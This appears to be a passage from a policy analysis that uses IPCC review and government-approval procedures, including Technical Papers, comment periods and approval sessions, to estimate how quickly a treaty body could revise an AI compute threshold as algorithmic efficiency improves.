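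Review matters more when the sources are weak. Peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume of the third assessment but only 36% in the volume on cutting emissions, according to an analysis the Council cites. Many of the people the Council consulted considered blogs, press releases and proprietary data unsuitable for an assessment. An assessment of algorithmic progress could hardly avoid such sources, because much of the best evidence is in blog posts, preprints and company records. The people writing it would have to check these sources themselves, so dropping a round of review would be riskier than for the physical science of climate change.

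### The final government round

Governments have at least eight weeks to comment in writing on the draft summary, and authors can learn from these comments which sentences governments are likely to attack at the approval session. *Changing climate change* describes how such advance notice helped in 2013 with the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. The authors had learned from earlier review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they prepared their text with care. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it at the session, and it was among the last things governments approved, but it stayed in the summary.

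The InterAcademy Council suggested requiring governments to raise every issue in writing beforehand, which would shorten the session. The Panel wrote the round of written comments into its rules in 2011, but its recorded decision doesn't prevent delegates from raising new points from the floor.

A treaty could cut the eight weeks for government review to four, but this would hurt governments with small staffs most. Hughes cites an IPCC survey in which 31.6% of respondents from developing countries and economies in transition hadn't carried out a government review of any report in the third or fourth assessment, compared with 12.5% of those from developed countries. Only 19 countries in the first group answered, and Hughes thinks the true gap is wider. Kenya and others have already asked for more time in the seventh cycle.

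Governments would need less time if the draft were only a few pages long and they could follow the data between reviews. Most would still have few people who could check an estimate of algorithmic progress, so the parties to a treaty might have to pay for shared technical staff.

### Line-by-line approval

An approval session is supposed to take about five days, but it usually ends with an all-night meeting, which gives an advantage to delegations with enough people to work in shifts. Quartz reported that the IPCC's chair said in 2023 that the Panel had "never finished an approval" on schedule.

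Most of the changes are small. Hughes found that delegates usually replace words or reorder sentences, which sometimes makes the text clearer. They also lengthen the summaries, which grew by 17% to 53% on average in the fourth and fifth assessments. The sixth assessment's summary on cutting emissions went from 31 pages to 53. Four researchers at the Carnegie Institution concluded that the approved summaries were longer but also clearer than the drafts. One of them, Chris Field, called the process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, but he had helped run these sessions as a working group co-chair.

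Governments can also remove findings that the authors stand by. At the 2014 session on cutting emissions, a small group spent three days discussing how to classify countries by income and emissions and couldn't agree. The session then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs from the summary. Some governments worried that others would use the classification against them in negotiations then under way for a new climate treaty. The authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. The findings also stayed in the full chapters, which governments only have to accept, but the summary is the part that officials are most likely to read.

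The main argument for approval is that it commits governments to the result. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes governments active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the summaries. Later negotiations offer some evidence of this. In 2023, Saudi Arabia wanted to delete "adverse" from a reference to the observed adverse effects of climate change. Denmark and Chile answered that governments had approved the word before, and it stayed in.

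But approval doesn't guarantee support. Four governments refused to welcome the 1.5°C report two months after the Panel approved it. Ownership is also uneven, because many governments barely take part. An average of 111 governments attended the sessions that approved the synthesis reports, and most countries sent a single delegate, who couldn't follow several small groups at once. Hughes counts about 30 core participants. In the working group sessions of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded.

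Governments could have a say over a compute cap without approving the experts' text. The ozone treaty already works roughly this way, with expert panels writing the assessments and governments adopting the limits. This would keep governments from deleting evidence, but it might not save much time. Hughes reports that delegates can spend hours on the three or four sentences that introduce a summary because nearly every delegation has an opinion about them, and the same would be true of the cap.

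Governments could make the decision faster in several ways:

- **Approval by section.** The InterAcademy Council suggested that governments endorse the summary section by section and concentrate on its main messages. They already treat the longer part of a Synthesis Report in this way. This is a small change, but it wouldn't help much with a single contested number.
- **Delegation.** The Council also proposed an Executive Committee of no more than 12 people to act between plenary sessions. It meant the committee for minor corrections and modest changes of scope, so letting a similar group set a cap would go much further. Countries without a seat would have little reason to accept the result.
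- **A vote.** A two-thirds majority, as in the ozone treaty, would stop a few governments from blocking a change. The IPCC has a weaker version of this, because it can record an objection and move on. In 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. A government might not give in so easily over a limit on its own companies.
- **A right to object within a set time.** The new number would take effect unless enough governments opposed it, as under the EU's AI Act. This is the fastest option that still gives every government a say. But a government that does no review would consent by default, and it might later deny that it had agreed to anything.

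None of these has replaced approval for a binding limit on AI, so nobody knows how willing governments would be to accept a limit set that way. That probably depends on whether they agree to the decision rule when they sign the treaty. A government that has agreed to majority voting can still resent losing, but it can't easily call the procedure illegitimate.

### The IPCC's own short route

The IPCC already has a faster procedure for documents called Technical Papers. If the UN climate conference requests one, the Bureau can agree to it without a plenary decision. Experts and governments review the draft at the same time for at least four weeks, and governments then comment on the revised version for at least four more. The authors finish the paper in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board and can have unresolved disagreements recorded in a footnote. The Panel doesn't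 accept or approve the finished paper.

The drawback is that authors can't assess new research. The IPCC's rules limit them to material from earlier IPCC reports and the parts of the cited studies that those reports relied on.

The most recent Technical Paper on the IPCC's *Technical Papers* page is from June 2008 and covers climate change and water. In April 2002, two international water programmes had asked for a special report on the subject. According to the IPCC's *Preparations for the Fourth Assessment Report* (2003), experts who met that November thought a special report in 2005 or 2006 would soon be outdated, because the fourth assessment was due shortly afterwards. The meeting also rejected a quick Technical Paper based on the third assessment, because it would have contained nothing new for water specialists, according to *Scoping Paper for a Possible Technical Paper on Climate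 Change and Water* (Kundzewicz and Mata, 2003). The remaining option was to wait for the fourth assessment and summarise it.

According to *Technical Paper* (Palutikof, 2008), the first author meeting was in February 2007 and the paper was finished in April 2008. The IPCC's *Progress Report* (2007) gives exact dates for the steps in between, including the planned dates of the second review.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate weeks |
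|---|---|---|
| Writing the first draft | February to 21 May 2007 | 13 |
| Expert and government review | 21 May to 17 June 2007 | 4 |
| Revising the draft and preparing the next review | 17 June to 26 November 2007 | 23 |
| Final government review | 26 November to 24 December 2007 | 4 |
| Finishing the paper with the Bureau | 24 December 2007 to April 2008 | 15 |

The water paper took six years from the original request and 14 months from the first author meeting. The 1.5°C report, which assessed new research and went through line-by-line approval, took 19 months from its first author meeting. Shorter reviews and no approval session therefore saved only about five months, even though the water paper's authors had much less to assess.

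Reviewers seem to have coped with the short deadlines. They sent about 2,300 comments in the first four weeks, including 700 from governments. The authors, who were volunteers, then took 23 weeks to revise the draft and prepare it for the second review. They didn't meet to discuss the comments until August. A treaty body with paid staff could probably work much faster.

Most of the paper's evidence came from the fourth assessment and was already old. Governments had approved the last working group report of that cycle in May 2007, 11 months before the authors finished the paper. A compute review under the same rule could be outdated when it is published, no matter how quickly its authors worked.

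The rule has one useful exception, which allows a Technical Paper to include runs of models from earlier reports with new emission profiles to test how sensitive the results are. A compute treaty could extend this idea by setting the method for estimating efficiency in a full assessment every few years and applying it to new data in short updates in between. The updates could then skip the broader review and still use new evidence.

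### Two illustrative timetables

The IPCC's minimum review periods are 6, 8 and 8 weeks. With a one-week approval session, the total is 23 weeks, not including drafting. The first timetable below adds very fast drafting to those minimums. The second also merges the two expert reviews, halves the remaining comment periods and drops the approval session. Both are illustrations, and the IPCC has never worked at either pace.

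| Step | Existing minimums, in weeks | Stripped version, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4 | 4 |
| Expert review | 6 | – |
| Revision | 2 | – |
| Expert and government review | 8 | 4 |
| Revision | 2 | 2 |
| Government comments | 8 | 4 |
| Completion | 2 | 2 |
| Approval session | 1 | – |
| **Total** | **33** | **16** |

If the newest evidence dates from the first day of drafting, the evidence lag is 7.6 months in the first timetable and 3.7 months in the second. The threshold can stay in force for the total time that a given drift allows, minus this lag.

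| Pace of improvement | 33 weeks, twofold drift | 33 weeks, fourfold drift | 16 weeks, twofold drift | 16 weeks, fourfold drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 6 | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| Halving every 8 months | Under half a month | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Halving every 5 months | None | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Tenfold a year | None | None | None | 3.5 |

At a halving time of eight months, the stripped-down version would allow yearly revisions if governments tolerated a fourfold drift. If they tolerated only a twofold drift, each threshold would last about four months, and the next review would have to start less than three weeks after the last one ended. Governments would then spend eight of every 19 weeks commenting on drafts, which few could sustain.

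Neither timetable includes time for governments to adopt the threshold. If a separate three-month period for objections followed the stripped review, a threshold with a twofold drift would last little more than a month. Governments could avoid this delay by raising objections during their four-week comment period.

Authors could also shorten the lag by accepting new data until the end of the revision in week 10. The evidence would then be only six weeks old when the threshold took effect, and a threshold with a twofold drift would last more than six months. But outside experts would never review the newest data, which might matter most.

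Some evidence suggests that experts can work this fast. The InterAcademy Council's committee of 12 had about four months to review the IPCC. It held three meetings, took comments from more than 400 people and had 12 outside experts review its draft, although it had to leave some issues aside. Governments took much longer to act on the report, which they received at the end of August 2010. They adopted their revised procedures in November 2011, nearly 15 months later.

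### Cheap cuts and costly cuts

The stripped version is 84 weeks shorter than the 1.5°C report's timetable. The next table shows where the savings come from.

| Change | Weeks saved |
|---|---|
| Using a standing panel instead of recruiting authors | 18 |
| Writing the first draft in 4 weeks instead of 21 | 17 |
| Dropping the separate expert review and the revision after it | 22 |
| Allowing 4 weeks instead of 8 for each remaining review | 8 |
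| Revising the draft in 2 weeks instead of 14 | 12 |
| Completing the text in 2 weeks instead of 8 | 6 |
| Dropping the approval session | 1 |

The least damaging savings come from using a standing panel and writing faster, which together account for 53 of the 84 weeks. Reviewers and governments would lose little, as long as the question stayed narrow, the treaty paid for full-time staff, and developers had to supply the data. Without that data, authors would have to search for evidence as IPCC authors do, and four weeks wouldn't be enough.

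Dropping the separate expert review is the single change that saves the most time, but it is also the riskiest. Governments can correct a cap that is too low at the next revision, but if an error makes it too high, someone may train a dangerous model before anyone notices. Keeping a six-week expert review and a two-week revision would lengthen the stripped-down version to 24 weeks. With a halving time of eight months, a threshold allowed to drift fourfold would still last more than ten months, so the extra check seems worth the time unless progress is much faster.

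Halving the comment periods saves only eight weeks and mostly burdens the governments that already find it hardest to take part. If a treaty needs their support, it might be better to keep at least one of the longer periods.

Dropping the approval session saves only one week. The main reason to replace it is that a session can end without agreement, as the talks on the seventh assessment's schedule repeatedly have. Delegation, voting and a right to object would all reduce that risk, but governments would have to negotiate the new rule before they signed the treaty. If a single objection could block a lower cap, the rule would still require consensus, but with a deadline for objecting. If blocking it took objections from a third of the parties, the United States or China could be overruled, and either might refuse to join on those terms.
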